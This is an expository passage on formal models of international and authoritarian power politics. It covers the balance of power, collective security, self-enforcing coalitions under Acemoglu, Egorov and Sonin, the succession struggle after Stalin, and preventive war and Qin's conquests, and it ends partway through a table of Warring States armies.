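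It does not work here, because X foresees W's response. Once threatened, W would give V 50 units before the attack. V would then have half, and X would not get its 50. Y would reason the same way if V approached it together with Z. V can therefore do no better than to give W 70 units and keep 30.

The holdings are the same as after the failed attack on Z. This time W and its partners started the conflict and took resources, though all of them went to W. X and Y joined because they might have gained a share and because a frozen system would keep them safe. V could have avoided the loss by threatening W first, with X's help, and W would then have transferred 50 to V.

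A foresighted actor therefore judges an offer by where the bargaining will end, which may have little to do with the offer's terms. Some counterthreats that were viable in the static theory are worthless under the sequential rules.

### What happens to the weak when threats come one after another

In these examples, the weakest actors survive largely because the first large threat ends the game. D can survive by the same kind of luck in the running example of (81, 80, 60, 40). If B and C open the game by threatening A, A gives B 50.5 units, the holdings become (30.5, 130.5, 60, 40), and D loses nothing.

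But if threats can come in sequence, the others have no reason to start with the largest prize. A, B and C can first threaten D alone and divide its 40 units as before, leaving them with roughly 96, 94 and 71 units. B and C can then threaten A, who has to give B only about 36 units this time. A gains from joining the first threat even though it is the target of the second, because it finishes with about 60 units instead of 30.5. C finishes with 71 instead of 60, and B reaches half the total in either case.

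If actors can announce threats in sequence, inessential actors cannot ensure their survival, and perhaps small essential ones cannot either. Niou and Ordeshook (1991) concluded in *Realism Versus Neoliberalism* that a balance-of-power equilibrium does not guarantee every country's security, and that countries in such an equilibrium have to watch their relative share of resources.

Z defeated the threat from V and W, but it is also the clearest example of the danger to a small essential actor. Suppose that W, X and Y attack instead and take Z's 20 units, with 5 each going to W and X and 10 to Y. The distribution would become (100, 85, 65, 50, 0). This division secures Y's position, because W and X would together hold exactly 150 and would still need Y to defeat V.

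Z belongs to only two minimal winning coalitions, so it has two possible replies. It can ask W and X to join it against V, or ask V and Y to join it against W. W would gladly accept the first offer, but X would refuse because it would expect V to buy off W, leaving X with 60 units when it could have had 65. Y would refuse the second offer because it would expect W to buy off V, leaving Y with 40 units when it could have had 50. Z needs either X or Y, and both prefer a small certain gain at Z's expense to a large promised gain that they will never collect.

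By Theorem 1, Z is safe because it is essential. Under the static rules, Z could have outbid the attackers, for example by offering X 30 of V's 100 units. With foresight about transfers, an actor can be essential and still be unable to make an offer that its necessary partners believe. Z survived the first time because V and W kept all the spoils, so X had no stake in Z's removal.

Z may still survive, because W has less reason than its partners to act against it. W mainly wants the payment from V, and while W is helping to take 5 units from Z, V may threaten W first. If W refuses to delay seeking that payment, Z survives. The outcome depends on who moves next, which the resources alone do not determine.

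### Actors without memories who will not gamble

These conclusions depend on each actor being able to predict how the others will respond to a threat. Actors can do this when strategies are stationary, meaning that each actor considers only the current holdings and the current proposal. An actor with such a strategy always responds to the same situation in the same way, regardless of who attacked whom before. X can therefore be sure that W would transfer resources to V.

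Stationarity also means nobody punishes past conduct, so A, B and C can remove D and then deal with one another as though nothing had happened. Actors with memories could refuse to ally with anyone who had joined such an attack, or give up more to defend a partner who had once defended them. Niou and Ordeshook showed in 1991 that a different set of strategies in the same kind of game can support a security pact that protects every member, although these strategies form a weaker equilibrium. What happens to an inessential actor under anarchy therefore depends partly on how the others expect one another to behave.

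Stationarity, which rules out responding to past conduct, is a strong assumption for real governments, whose diplomats spend much of their time on reputations and old grievances. The model uses it to isolate what power alone can do. If the weak are safe even among actors who hold no grudges and honour no debts, their safety does not depend on goodwill. But an actor who is in danger under stationary strategies may still find allies when strategies can depend on the past.

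Because survival comes first, the actors also refuse any chance of elimination, however small. This is why a target hands over resources when it might have fought back. The middle country in (120, 100, 80), for example, can hand over 30 units and keep 70 for certain. If it instead makes a counterthreat to the smallest country, it can expect to finish with 150 if the smallest accepts, but it is destroyed if the smallest refuses. An actor that cared only about its average holdings would make the counterthreat whenever it put the chance of acceptance above about 47 per cent (70 divided by 150), but one that puts survival first would do so only if it were certain the smallest country would accept.

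The same caution keeps the peace after the payment. At (150, 70, 80), if the country with 80 units would risk helping the largest country in return for another 70, the country with 70 would be eliminated, and the freeze that ends the game would not hold.

*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models politics inside an authoritarian regime, where three agents share the spoils of office according to their power. Chance decides each conflict, with odds that depend on the contestants' strength, so the stronger side can lose. Two agents may unite to remove the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. Kaplan's warning need not stop them, since each has some chance of winning the second fight as well. Two of the three may also fight while the third stays out.

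The difference affects how much protection an essential actor can expect from its enemies' fear of one another. In the threat game, a potential attacker holds back because it knows it would be eliminated next. If it thinks it would only have to fight next, and might win, the essential actor can no longer count on being needed.

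## The view that weaker actors are protected too

Theorem 1 does not protect D, and under the sequential rules even an essential actor such as Z may find no partner who believes its offers. However, in *The Balance of Power*, an article with the same title as the book by Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, Horowitz (2001) argued that the balance protects more than earlier models had found, including actors' resources as well as their survival.

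Which actors are protected depends on what it takes to deter an attack. Under what Horowitz calls the strong assumption, the threatened country must itself be a potential crucial partner in the coalition that deters the threat. Essential actors, meaning the members of minimal winning coalitions, then lose nothing. Under a weaker assumption, which he describes as the traditional one, any coalition that can deter the threat is enough, whether or not it needs the victim, so inessential actors lose nothing either. The first assumption is "strong" in that it demands more, so it protects fewer actors.

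The running example, (81, 80, 60, 40), illustrates how far apart the verdicts are.

| Basis of protection | A, B and C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Survive, but may lose resources | May be eliminated |
| Horowitz: the victim must be a crucial partner | Lose nothing | No guarantee |
| Horowitz: some coalition must be available | Lose nothing | Loses nothing |

Horowitz thought that these results could reconcile seemingly contradictory views in the literature. Quincy Wright, for example, expected all the other actors to combine against an aggressor, without considering whether they needed the victim's help. Under Theorem 1, the victim's survival can depend on whether they do, so an actor can be eliminated even where Wright would have expected the others to rescue it.

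### How an essential actor could keep everything

Theorem 2 seems to contradict even the more modest of these guarantees. In the running example, A, B and C are all essential, but no actor holds half of the total, so by that theorem the others can force some actor to give up resources.

Both results can be true if they concern different moments. In Theorem 2, the attacker has already made a threat, and the target pays to end it. Horowitz writes about deterring threats, and an attacker too afraid to make a threat collects no payment.

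Three actors with 100 units each show how deterrence might work. A and B consider dividing C's resources, which would leave them with 150 each. C can offer B the same 150 at A's expense, making B indifferent between the two plans. A's survival is then in doubt as well as C's, because A cannot be sure that B will stay with it, and B cannot be sure of A either. If neither A nor B will accept any risk of elimination, neither will move against C, and C keeps its 100 units.

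However, C is just as cautious, and it can end the danger for certain by giving A 50 units. If A and B expect this transfer, they have little to fear from threatening C. Essential actors are therefore sure to keep their resources only if targets cannot or will not make such a transfer. Snyder found no state that had made one, which fits poorly with Theorem 1 but supports Horowitz's argument. Where no one can make the transfer, the target can only look for allies among its attackers, and each attacker has to consider that its partners may abandon it to join the target.

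### Who would defend the fourth actor

Suppose A proposes to B that they split D's 40 units, which would leave (101, 100, 60, 0). D cannot be a crucial partner in any coalition that stops them, so under the strong assumption it has no guarantee. But B and C together hold 140 units and can defeat A without D, so they could deter A if B changed sides. The weaker assumption requires only that such a coalition be available. In any system without a predominant actor, one always is, because the others together are at least as strong as any single attacker.

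B could also gain by joining C to threaten A. It can extract 50.5 units this way, whereas its share of D's resources would have been 20. If B had proposed the attack on D, A would have the same incentive to turn on B, since A and C could then extract 49.5 units from B. Whoever starts an attack on D to gain 20 units therefore risks losing about 50.

B and C might have another reason to keep D alive if they went on to destroy A. With both A and D gone, B and C would be safe from each other only if their holdings were exactly equal. If they spare D, their holdings can differ. For instance, they could divide A's 81 units into 45 for B and 36 for C, leaving holdings of (0, 125, 96, 40). Any two of the three survivors could then defeat the third, and C could call on D if B attacked it. But as long as A survives, C can call on A instead and doesn't need D for this purpose.

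### When the protection fails

The second half of Horowitz's argument is that several factors, alone or together, may cause the mechanism to fail, so he did not conclude that states are safe in practice. His examples translate easily to the running example.

One threat to this protection is uncertainty combined with risk-loving preferences. If A doubts that B will stay loyal, A will leave D alone if it is cautious, but may move against D if it enjoys a gamble. Conflict-averse preferences can weaken the protection just as much. If B and C dislike war so much that they would pass up 50.5 units to avoid it, A has nothing to fear from them. An equal dislike of war would restrain A too, so the danger is greatest where most actors are peaceful and one is not.

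Offensive advantages in technology matter because defenders need time to react. If A can seize D's 40 units before anyone responds, it will hold 121 and need just over 9.5 more to become predominant. B and C can still defeat it then, but they may not get another chance. Horowitz also lists economic growth, since it changes the resources on which every calculation depends.

His last example is technological or political rigidity in how countries form alliances and rivalries. Suppose an old feud prevents B and C from fighting on the same side. B and D together hold only 120 units, and C and D only 100, so no possible coalition can defeat A. A can choose either B or C as its partner and take resources from the others without risk. Rigid alliances are more harmful when offence is fast, because a slow coalition is of little use against a quick attack.

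Horowitz recommended that tests of the theory concentrate on how much each of these factors matters. This is sensible, because the destruction of a weak state does not refute a theory that names the conditions under which weak states fall. But with so many conditions, a researcher can find one to explain almost any failure after the fact. The tests would be informative only if researchers measured the factors before they knew which states had survived.

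### A promise to defend everyone

The defence of D also has a gap that is not on the list. The resources alone do not explain why B and C would wait until A had attacked D, since they can extract 50.5 units from A at any time. A shared rule of conduct could explain the wait. Under collective security, everyone promises not to threaten anyone and to punish whoever does.

Niou and Ordeshook studied this rule in 1991 in a game of sequential threats, and found that both collective security and a balance of power can be equilibria. They associated collective security with the neoliberals, who expect trade and shared institutions to support cooperation even without a world government. The actors may have the same resources and moves in both equilibria, but they behave differently because they expect different things of one another.

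In the system (100, 80, 60, 40, 20), no actor gains by breaking the promise alone. Suppose V breaks it by inviting W to share Z's 20 units. W refuses and joins X and Y in threatening V, which has to give W 70 units, as it did in the threat game. If W or X defected instead, it would have to give V 50 units. Y and Z have too few units to raise anyone to half of the total, so either could lose everything by defecting.

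The pact holds in this way when there are at least four essential actors. With three, it is weak, because the only bystander who could punish an attack is also the only accomplice the attacker could recruit. In (120, 100, 80), the largest country might invite the smallest to threaten the middle one. The smallest keeps its 80 units whichever side it takes, so it is indifferent between keeping its promise and breaking it.

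Even with five essential actors, several of them may gain by defecting together, which is what Niou and Ordeshook mean when they say the equilibrium is not strong. For example, W, X and Y can all gain by dividing Z's 20 units as before, provided that the survivors then go back to leaving one another alone.

The equilibrium is also not necessarily perfect, which means that members may not want to carry out their promises when the time comes. This matters most when they commit themselves one after another. Suppose W, Y and X decide in that order whether to attack Z, and each sees the earlier decisions. If W and Y have chosen to attack by X's turn, X joins them, because it would gain 5 units from the attack and nothing from helping V and Z to punish W, who would buy off V. Y expects X to join, so it joins too, and W moves first because it expects both of them to follow. Each of the three would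 have kept its promise if it had expected the other two to keep theirs.

X gains only 5 units by breaking its promise here, so a modest interest in Z's survival, such as trade with Z worth more than 5 units, would be enough to make X keep its promise. Niou and Ordeshook therefore gave institutions a critical role in stabilising collective security, because institutions help countries realise the mutual gains available in the world economy.

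Collective security would in turn make trade easier. Suppose V offers Z an agreement that would add 40 units to V's resources and 5 to Z's. The holdings would become (140, 80, 60, 40, 25). Z would be richer but no longer essential, because the most even split of the other four is 180 against 140, a gap too large for Z's 25 units to close. Z should therefore turn the offer down in a balance of power, but if it can rely on collective security, it can accept and ignore how much more V gains. Realists and neoliberals had long argued over whether states pursue relative or absolute gains. Niou and Ordeshook concluded from this kind of case in 1994 that such goals follow from the equilibrium that states have reached. They thought scholars should instead study how countries come to coordinate on one equilibrium and how they can signal their commitment to it.

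Niou and Ordeshook state that collective security ensures everyone's sovereignty, and they make no exception for inessential members. Suppose a sixth actor with 10 units joins the other five, bringing the total to 310. The newcomer is inessential because it cannot turn any losing coalition into a winning one. If V attacks it alone, W, X and Y can still punish V, which would have to give W 75 units. The reward for punishing V comes from V's own resources, so it does not depend on whether the victim is essential. An inessential member is therefore as safe as Z from a single defector.

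The newcomer is less safe when the others act together. All five could take 2 units each from it, and no one would be left outside the plot to punish them. D's position is worse, because only three members of its system are essential. No matter how many actors like D joined the pact, A, B and C would remain the only ones whose promises counted, and any two of them could defeat everyone else.

### Buying off the defenders

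Those who hold that a victim survives only if it is itself pivotal have a strong argument against relying on either kind of protection. A defender who does not need the victim can accept a bribe, which the attacker can pay out of the victim's own resources.

When B and C defend D, B collects 50.5 units from A. C receives nothing, although B could not have threatened A without C. A can offer C more by proposing that the three divide D's resources roughly in proportion to their own, which would give C about 11 units and B about 14. B loses nothing by waiting, because it can still threaten A afterwards.

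D cannot outbid A. Any two of the three large actors can take D's resources whatever the third does, so D has to keep at least two of them out of the attack. The remaining one could offer either of those two almost all of D's 40 units. To match that, D would have to give nearly 40 to each, about 80 in all, twice what it has.

An essential victim can bargain much better than an inessential one. If A and B attack C, C can offer B A's 81 units in return for B's help, because B cannot take them without C. D can offer only its own resources.

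C also has no reason to defend D for fear of being next. Once D is gone, C is the smallest of three actors, and in the threat game the smallest of three keeps everything it has.

A is no safer if it leaves D alone. A defender of the weaker assumption could answer that B and C might turn on A after the three have agreed to attack D but before they divide the spoils, and A would then lose 50.5 units instead of gaining the 15 it had hoped for. But B and C can do that whether or not A has proposed the attack. If anything, the proposal protects A for a while, since C would rather share D's resources before it helps B against A.

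D would be safe if at least two of the three large actors would lose more from its disappearance than they could gain by dividing its resources. Trade might achieve this if D produced something they could not easily replace or take by force. D's safety would then depend on the value of what it produced, and little on the balance of power.

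## The view that survival depends on which winners can trust one another

Stronger actors might have reasons other than trade to keep D alive. If A is going to be destroyed, C has a reason to spare D, because C would otherwise be left alone with the stronger B.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) built a general theory on this kind of foresight in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They had in mind juntas and politburos, whose members can jail or kill one another and have no court to enforce their bargains. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, describe this as the extreme case, in which no commitment is possible. Victors cannot bind themselves to spare one another, so before joining a winning coalition, an actor must work out who will remain after any later purges.

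### How to find the survivors

Each actor has a fixed amount of power, which corresponds to resources in the other models. A group wins within a larger group if it holds more than a fraction α of the larger group's power. The supermajority parameter, α, is at least one half, which gives ordinary majority rule, and less than one. A winning group can eliminate everyone else in the larger group. Eliminated actors take no further part, and the survivors can then eliminate one another by the same rule.

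A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both self-enforcing and able to win within it. The definition refers to itself but is not circular, because it depends only on smaller groups, so one can start with single actors and work upwards.

A single actor is self-enforcing because nobody is left to eliminate it. Under majority rule, an unequal pair is not self-enforcing, because the stronger member can eliminate the weaker. A coalition of three is self-enforcing as long as no member is stronger than the other two combined, as in Wagner's game. No two members will eliminate the third, because the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker. A coalition of four fails if one member is stronger than the other three combined, or if three members hold a majority and could trust one another after eliminating the fourth.

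When several self-enforcing coalitions are able to win, the model selects the one with the least total power, because the survivors divide everything in proportion to their power. A member with 60 units gets a third of the total in a coalition of 180 but only a quarter in a coalition of 240. Anyone who belongs to both coalitions therefore prefers the weaker one, and its other members prefer it because they would die under the alternative. Together they have enough power to impose it. If no two coalitions are exactly equal in power, this rule always selects a single coalition.

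Acemoglu and colleagues also modelled the process as a game. An actor proposes a coalition and its members vote on it. If members with enough power accept, everyone outside the coalition dies and the survivors play again. Actors who look ahead accept only the coalition that will last, so the game ends with the same survivors.

### Two systems with the same pivotal actors

Under majority rule, the systems (3, 4, 5, 10) and (2, 4, 7, 10) have the same minimal winning coalitions. In each, the actor with 10 can win with any one of the others, or the other three can win together. Every actor is therefore essential and, by Theorem 1, would be safe.

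Under the new rule, each system loses one actor, the strongest in one and the weakest in the other. No pair can last, so the survivors must be three actors, none of them predominant.

| Actor outside the coalition | Strongest member against the other two in (3, 4, 5, 10) | Strongest member against the other two in (2, 4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 5 against 7: self-enforcing | 7 against 6: not self-enforcing |
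| The second strongest | 10 against 7: not self-enforcing | 10 against 6: not self-enforcing |
| The second weakest | 10 against 8: not self-enforcing | 10 against 9: not self-enforcing |
| The weakest | 10 against 9: not self-enforcing | 10 against 11: self-enforcing |

In (3, 4, 5, 10), the strongest actor is too strong for any two of the others to restrain. Any actor that joined it would share in the victory but then be eliminated by it. The three weaker actors together hold 12 of the 22 units, and none of them can dominate the other two, so they join forces and eliminate the strongest.

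In (2, 4, 7, 10), the three weaker actors could also defeat the strongest, with 13 units against 10. But the actor with 7 would then be stronger than its two partners together, so they refuse to help it. The actors with 4 and 7 can keep the strongest in check with 11 units against its 10. The actors with 4, 7 and 10 can trust one another, and they do not need the actor with 2.

The lists of winning coalitions are identical, so no theory based only on which actors can turn a losing coalition into a winning one could explain why different actors are eliminated. An actor is essential if some winning coalition would lose without it, but this doesn't protect the actor if every such coalition would break up after winning.

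### The strongest falls and the fourth actor survives

In the running example of (81, 80, 60, 40), any three actors have a majority, and no group of three has a predominant member. All four such groups are therefore self-enforcing, and the choice between them depends on their total power.

| Coalition | Total power | A's share | B's share | C's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 221 | 36.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% | None |
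| A, B and D | 201 | 40.3% | 39.8% | None | 19.9% |
| A, C and D | 181 | 44.8% | None | 33.1% | 22.1% |
| B, C and D | 180 | None | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

B, C and D each do best in the last of these coalitions, so they eliminate A. In Egorov and Sonin's version of the model, the survivors divide the victim's power in proportion to their own. B gets 36 of A's 81 units, C gets 27 and D gets 18, so B now has 116, C has 87 and D has 58. No one has more than half of the 261 units, and any two can still defeat the third.

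The result meets all the axioms in the 2008 paper. The rule must select at least one coalition of existing actors, and it selects B, C and D. The coalition must be able to win, and its 180 units are more than the required 130.5. It must also be self-enforcing, and it is, because B's 80 units are fewer than the 100 that C and D hold together, and no pair would last. Finally, no other winning, self-enforcing coalition may have less total power, and the next smallest has 181.

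D is inessential in the system of four, and B and C could defeat A without its help. They keep D because C needs protection from B once A is eliminated. A could protect C just as well but would claim a much larger share. Any two of the large actors need a third to keep them from attacking each other, and D claims the smallest share for filling that role.

How far this favours D depends on its own size. Suppose the other three keep their 81, 80 and 60 units.

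- With less than 1 unit, D dies. It cannot make up the difference between A and B, so A, B and C are the only three who can trust one another.
- With between 1 and 20 units, D survives with A and B, and C dies. D can now prevent A from overpowering B, and it claims less than C would.
- With between 20 and 81 units, D survives with B and C, and A dies.
- With between 81 and 221 units, D is the strongest actor, and the other three eliminate it.
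- With more than 221 units, D is predominant and eliminates everyone else.

Under Theorem 1, D is in danger with fewer than 59 units and safe with 59 or more. Here, however, an actor with 15 units is safe and one with 100 is not. This contradicts Niou and Ordeshook's lemma that a stronger actor is never less safe than a weaker one.

D's survival is less sensitive to small changes than A's fall. C would get 87 units in a coalition with B and D, and about 86.5 with A and D. If A could offer C one extra unit, C would help A destroy B instead. An old friendship or a small mistake about who is stronger could have the same effect. D would survive in either case. To eliminate D, the three large actors would have to give up the much larger shares that two of them could get by joining D against the third.

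### Why everyone who remains can tip a coalition

Some actors that are safe under Theorem 1 do not survive in this model, but the two theories agree about the systems in which purges end. Under majority rule, and barring exact ties, every member of the final coalition is essential within it.

Suppose it did, and call the final coalition S and the inessential member d. The other members of S can win without d, because otherwise d would be essential to their winning. They cannot be self-enforcing as a group, because they would then purge d and S would not be final. So some smaller group U among them must be self-enforcing and hold a majority of their power.

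U cannot also hold a majority in S, or it would purge everyone else, including d. So the members of S outside U, including d, must have the majority. Without d, the rest of that group is weaker than U and loses. Since d turns a losing group into a winning one, it is essential after all.

The final coalition would therefore also be stable under Theorem 1. The reverse does not hold, since every actor in (3, 4, 5, 10) is essential and yet the system loses its strongest member. An actor can also become essential when another is removed. D cannot turn any losing coalition among A, B and C into a winning one, but once A is gone, D can join either B or C to defeat the other.

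### One, three, seven or fifteen

If all the actors are nearly equal in power, their number determines whether they are safe from one another. Three can trust one another, as before. Among four, five or six, some group of three holds a majority and is self-enforcing, so the full group is not. Seven are safe because no three of them hold a majority, and any larger group that does, short of all seven, would not last. The next stable size is fifteen, because seven is less than half of it. Egorov and Sonin give the general rule that a group of equals, allowing for slight differences in power, is stable if and only if its size is one less than a power of two.

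With ten nearly equal actors, for example, the seven weakest eliminate the three strongest. Adding a tenth actor to a group of nine would not change the number of survivors, but the newcomer might take the place of one of them.

Under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition is also fragile. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that adding or removing any one member stops it from being self-enforcing. Two separate self-enforcing coalitions can never merge into a larger one that lasts, because one of them will hold more than half of the combined power and can eliminate the other. A single actor counts as a self-enforcing coalition, so adding even one newcomer makes a coalition unstable. Removing a member does too, because if the remaining members were self-enforcing without that member, the original coalition could not have been stable with it.

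Sometimes an existing actor suffers instead of the newcomer. Suppose an actor with 50 units arrives while B, C and D still hold 80, 60 and 40. C, D and the newcomer hold 150 units together, the smallest total of any group of three, and none of the three is predominant, so they eliminate B. If the newcomer had 90 units instead, B, C and D would unite against it.

These results change if eliminating an actor takes more than a bare majority, as it might if defenders had an advantage. The running example then changes in a way readers might not expect.

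| Share of total power needed to win | Survivors |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | B, C and D |
| More than 60% | A and B |
| More than 65% | A, B, C and D |

A and B together hold 61.7 per cent of the total, so at a threshold of 60 per cent they can eliminate the other two. Afterwards A would have only slightly more than half of their combined power, too little to eliminate B. They can trust each other without a third actor, so they have no reason to spare C or D. At a threshold of 65 per cent, A and B would need help from C or D. Neither will help, because A and B could then eliminate the helper too and live safely together. Every other plan fails for the same reason, so all four survive.

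A modest advantage for defenders can therefore doom actors outside the winning coalition, because it takes less of an advantage to protect the winners from one another than to protect outsiders from the winners. In (3, 4, 5, 10), the same rise to 60 per cent saves the strongest actor, because the other three no longer have enough power to eliminate it. The strongest actor instead joins the actors with 3 and 4, and together they eliminate the actor with 5.

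### The Politburo after Stalin

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrated the theory with the struggle to succeed Joseph Stalin. They gave Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin powers of 3, 4 and 5, the security chief Lavrentiy Beria 10, and Stalin 20. The group of five is self-enforcing. Stalin's 20 units fall just short of the other four's combined 22, but they exceed the total of any three, so no smaller group that includes him would last. The other four could defeat him, but the remaining three could then remove Beria, with 12 units to his 10.

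Stalin's death in March 1953 left power distributed as (3, 4, 5, 10), a case in which the three weakest actors eliminate the strongest. Beria was the strongest, and his colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December.

Beria's fall does not depend much on the exact numbers. If the other three have 3, 4 and 5, he falls with any power between 5 and 12. The stability of the group under Stalin depends more on the numbers, because it requires Stalin's power to be between 19 and 22. With 18, for instance, he could have joined Beria, Bulganin and Malenkov in a lasting coalition and eliminated Khrushchev. No one measured these men's power independently, and the numbers were chosen with the outcome already known.

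The story also leaves out what happened next. In the model, (3, 4, 5) is a final coalition, but Khrushchev, who is assigned the least power, outlasted both of his partners. Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and his place in the leadership in 1957, and Bulganin lost the premiership in 1958. Khrushchev had become head of the party in 1953 and used the post to promote his supporters, so his power did not stay at 3. We can represent this by changing the numbers in the model, but the model does not explain why they changed.

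Broader evidence supports the general idea more than the particular rule. Egorov and Sonin cite historians of Stalin's last decade, Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk, who concluded that even he could not act without first building a temporary coalition. They also cite research on Africa, where ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. Large coalitions fit a theory in which rulers keep more partners than they need to win. But leaders might also share power widely to prevent rebellions or win support in the regions, and the size of a cabinet alone does not show whether its members keep one another from carrying out a purge.

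### If power can change hands

In the model, a threatened actor cannot give away its power to save itself, which accounts for much of the disagreement with Theorem 1. In (3, 4, 5, 10), the strongest actor could escape by giving 6 units to the actor with 5. The holdings would become (3, 4, 11, 4). One actor would then hold exactly half the total, and no one would help it grow. The giver would lose more than half of its power but survive.

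Transfers could also make a pair trustworthy. The actors with 10 and 5 units could eliminate the other two and finish with 11 each, but only if the stronger partner kept a promise to take no more than 1 of the 7 units captured.

In the running example, even a tiny transfer would change who dies. If A gave B slightly more than half a unit, B would become the strongest actor. C and D would then prefer A as their partner, and B would die instead of A. B would therefore want to return the transfer immediately. When the strongest actor is the likely victim, the two strongest actors may each try to become weaker than the other.

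Whether any of this is possible depends on what power consists of. A state can cede a province or pay tribute, but a general cannot easily transfer his troops' loyalty, and a politician who resigns an office may keep the following that made him dangerous. Theorem 1 better fits power that can be transferred, while the theory of self-enforcing coalitions better fits power that is hard to transfer.

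### If the losers live on

D's protection in the running example also depends on A being permanently eliminated. In later work, Acemoglu and colleagues considered what happens when those who lose power survive and keep their say in who rules next. The ruling coalition is then the winning coalition with the least total power, which here is B and C, with 140 units. Because A is still alive to restrain B, C does not need D, which survives but gets no share.

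Jandoc and Juarez (2017) combined surviving losers with winners who grow stronger. Members of the winning coalition divide a prize in every round and add their shares to their power, while the losers can still join later coalitions. (The same economists took a related model into the laboratory in Jandoc and Juarez (2019), *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*.)

Suppose that four actors have 10, 8, 1.5 and 1 units of power, and that the winners split a prize of 3 equally in each round. If the two strongest formed a coalition and killed the others, the stronger partner could then kill the weaker one. It cannot do so while the two outsiders survive, because the weaker partner can always defeat it with their help. The partners receive equal shares, so the stronger one's lead stays at 2 units, while the outsiders have 2.5 units between them. The outsiders therefore make the coalition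 safe for its members, even though they receive none of the prize.

The outsiders do better if the winners divide the prize in proportion to their power. If the outsiders join the actor with 8 against the actor with 10, their ally takes most of the prize and grows to about 10.3. In the next round they would get a larger share by joining the other large actor, which is now the weaker one. They keep switching to whichever large actor has fallen behind.

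## The view that growth undoes a stable balance

In Jandoc and Juarez's model, actors grow only by winning. Governments can also grow by investing at home, but they cannot use the invested resources for defense in the meantime. Niou and Ordeshook (1987) studied the choice of whether to invest resources or keep them for defense in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to become too strong later.

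The model has two periods. In the first, each actor splits its resources between present defence and growth, knowing that the others are doing the same. In the second, surviving actors get back more than they invested in growth. An actor that keeps too little for defence may not survive to collect its returns, but if it keeps too much, the others may outgrow it.

### Equal growth rates, unequal growth

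Suppose four actors hold 120, 80, 60 and 40 units. Nobody holds more than half of the 300 units, and all four are essential. The three larger actors can each invest everything above 40. Once everyone defends with 40, any three can defeat the fourth, so each is still essential. If one actor kept only 39, it would no longer be essential, because two of the others would have 80 together, against 79 for that actor and the remaining one. The smallest actor has only 40, so it cannot safely invest anything.

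With a growth rate of 4, each invested unit becomes five. The largest actor ends up with the 40 units it kept and 400 from the 80 it invested. The full result is (440, 240, 140, 40). The largest now has more than the other three combined and can absorb them all.

Every actor had the same growth rate and needed the same 40 units for defence, but those units were a much smaller share of the largest actor's resources. That actor began with 40 per cent of all resources but had 80 of the 140 units available for investment, or 57 per cent. The faster everyone grows, the closer its share of total resources comes to 57 per cent. In this system, it becomes predominant at any growth rate above 3.

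The others can see this coming and could respond in several ways. Together they have 180 units, enough to fight a preventive war. But all three would have to take part, because even the actors with 80 and 60 units have no majority without the smallest. The largest actor could also defeat the other two if it won over any one of the three. The table compares some less drastic responses with doing nothing.

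| Response in the first period | Kept for defence by each survivor | Holdings after growth | Largest against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | (440, 240, 140, 40) | 440 to 420 |
| The largest gives 2 units to the second largest | 40 | (430, 250, 140, 40) | 430 to 430 |
| The three largest destroy the smallest | 20 | (520, 320, 220, 0) | 520 to 540 |
| All four agree to keep only 20 | 20 | (520, 320, 220, 120) | 520 to 660 |

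The attack on the smallest actor is surprising, since the smallest is no danger to anyone. It works because the three attackers can keep less for defence if they stand together. With 20 units each, they can defeat the victim's 40, and each of them is needed, because any two could only draw. All three can then invest more, and the two middle actors gain most in proportion to what they had been investing. Niou and Ordeshook's article prints 420 for the largest actor in this case, although its own formula gives 520. The conclusion holds with either figure, because the other two have 540. (The table leaves out the victim's own 40 units. Adding them after growth would not make the largest predominant as long as it took fewer than 30.)

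The attackers do need to trust one another. While each is down to 20 units, the victim is the strongest actor, and with one defector's help it could defeat the other two. If all four actors trusted one another that much, they could disarm to 20 together without any of them being eliminated. Each would finish with more than if all had kept 40, but none can safely disarm first.

### Two weak actors and one place

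Growth can also endanger weak actors when no actor is close to predominance. In (60, 60, 60, 30, 30), all five actors are essential at first. Two of the large ones hold exactly half of the 240 units, so they need a small one to win. If everyone keeps 30 for defence, only the large actors can invest, and a growth rate of 4 gives (180, 180, 180, 30, 30). Any two large actors then have a majority, so both small ones are inessential. Any positive growth rate has this effect, because it takes any two large actors past half.

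Niou and Ordeshook showed that one of the small actors can survive by helping to destroy the other. For example, all of the victim's 30 units could go to a single large actor. The holdings become (90, 60, 60, 30), and after growth (330, 180, 180, 30). The two actors with 180 now hold exactly half of the 720 units, so they need the small actor to defeat the largest. The small actor's position is precarious, because if either of the two had received even one of the victim's units, together they would have had a majority. The two also have little reason to cooperate in a plan that gives them nothing.

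The two small actors therefore have opposite interests, although they face the same danger. Either could be the one that survives, and each does better by approaching the large actors before the other does.

### Why free transfers should prevent all this

Niou and Ordeshook claimed that no actor can become predominant if actors can transfer resources freely. An actor on its way to predominance threatens the survival of all the others, and until it is predominant, they together have at least as much as it does. They can demand that it give up some resources before it grows. The rising actor would rather do so than risk a preventive war, and the amount can be very small. In (120, 80, 60, 40), giving up 2 units is enough at a growth rate of 4, and giving 10 units to either middle actor would be enough at any growth rate.

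But the outcome depends on who receives the transfer. If the largest actor gave 10 units to the smallest, every actor would need 50 units for defence, which would hurt the middle actors' investment more than the largest's. At any growth rate above 4, the largest would become predominant after all.

The argument also assumes that the others know how fast everyone will grow, that they act together in time, and that giving up resources reduces an actor's power. China's unification under Qin seems to contradict the claim, but Niou and Ordeshook explained it as a case that violated their assumptions.

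### How Qin defeated six rivals

During the Warring States period (475 to 221 BC), seven major kingdoms fought one another almost without interruption. All seven survived for more than a century. Then Qin conquered the other six in under ten years. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) gives estimates of the kingdoms' armies late in the period, when Qin had about 800,000 soldiers. The last column below shows how many soldiers Qin would have had if it had absorbed each defeated army in full.

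| Kingdom | Army | Conquered | Qin's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 300,000 | 230 BC | 1,100,000 |
| Wei | 400,000 | 225 BC | 1,500,000 |
| Chu | 800,000 | 223 BC | 2,300,000 |
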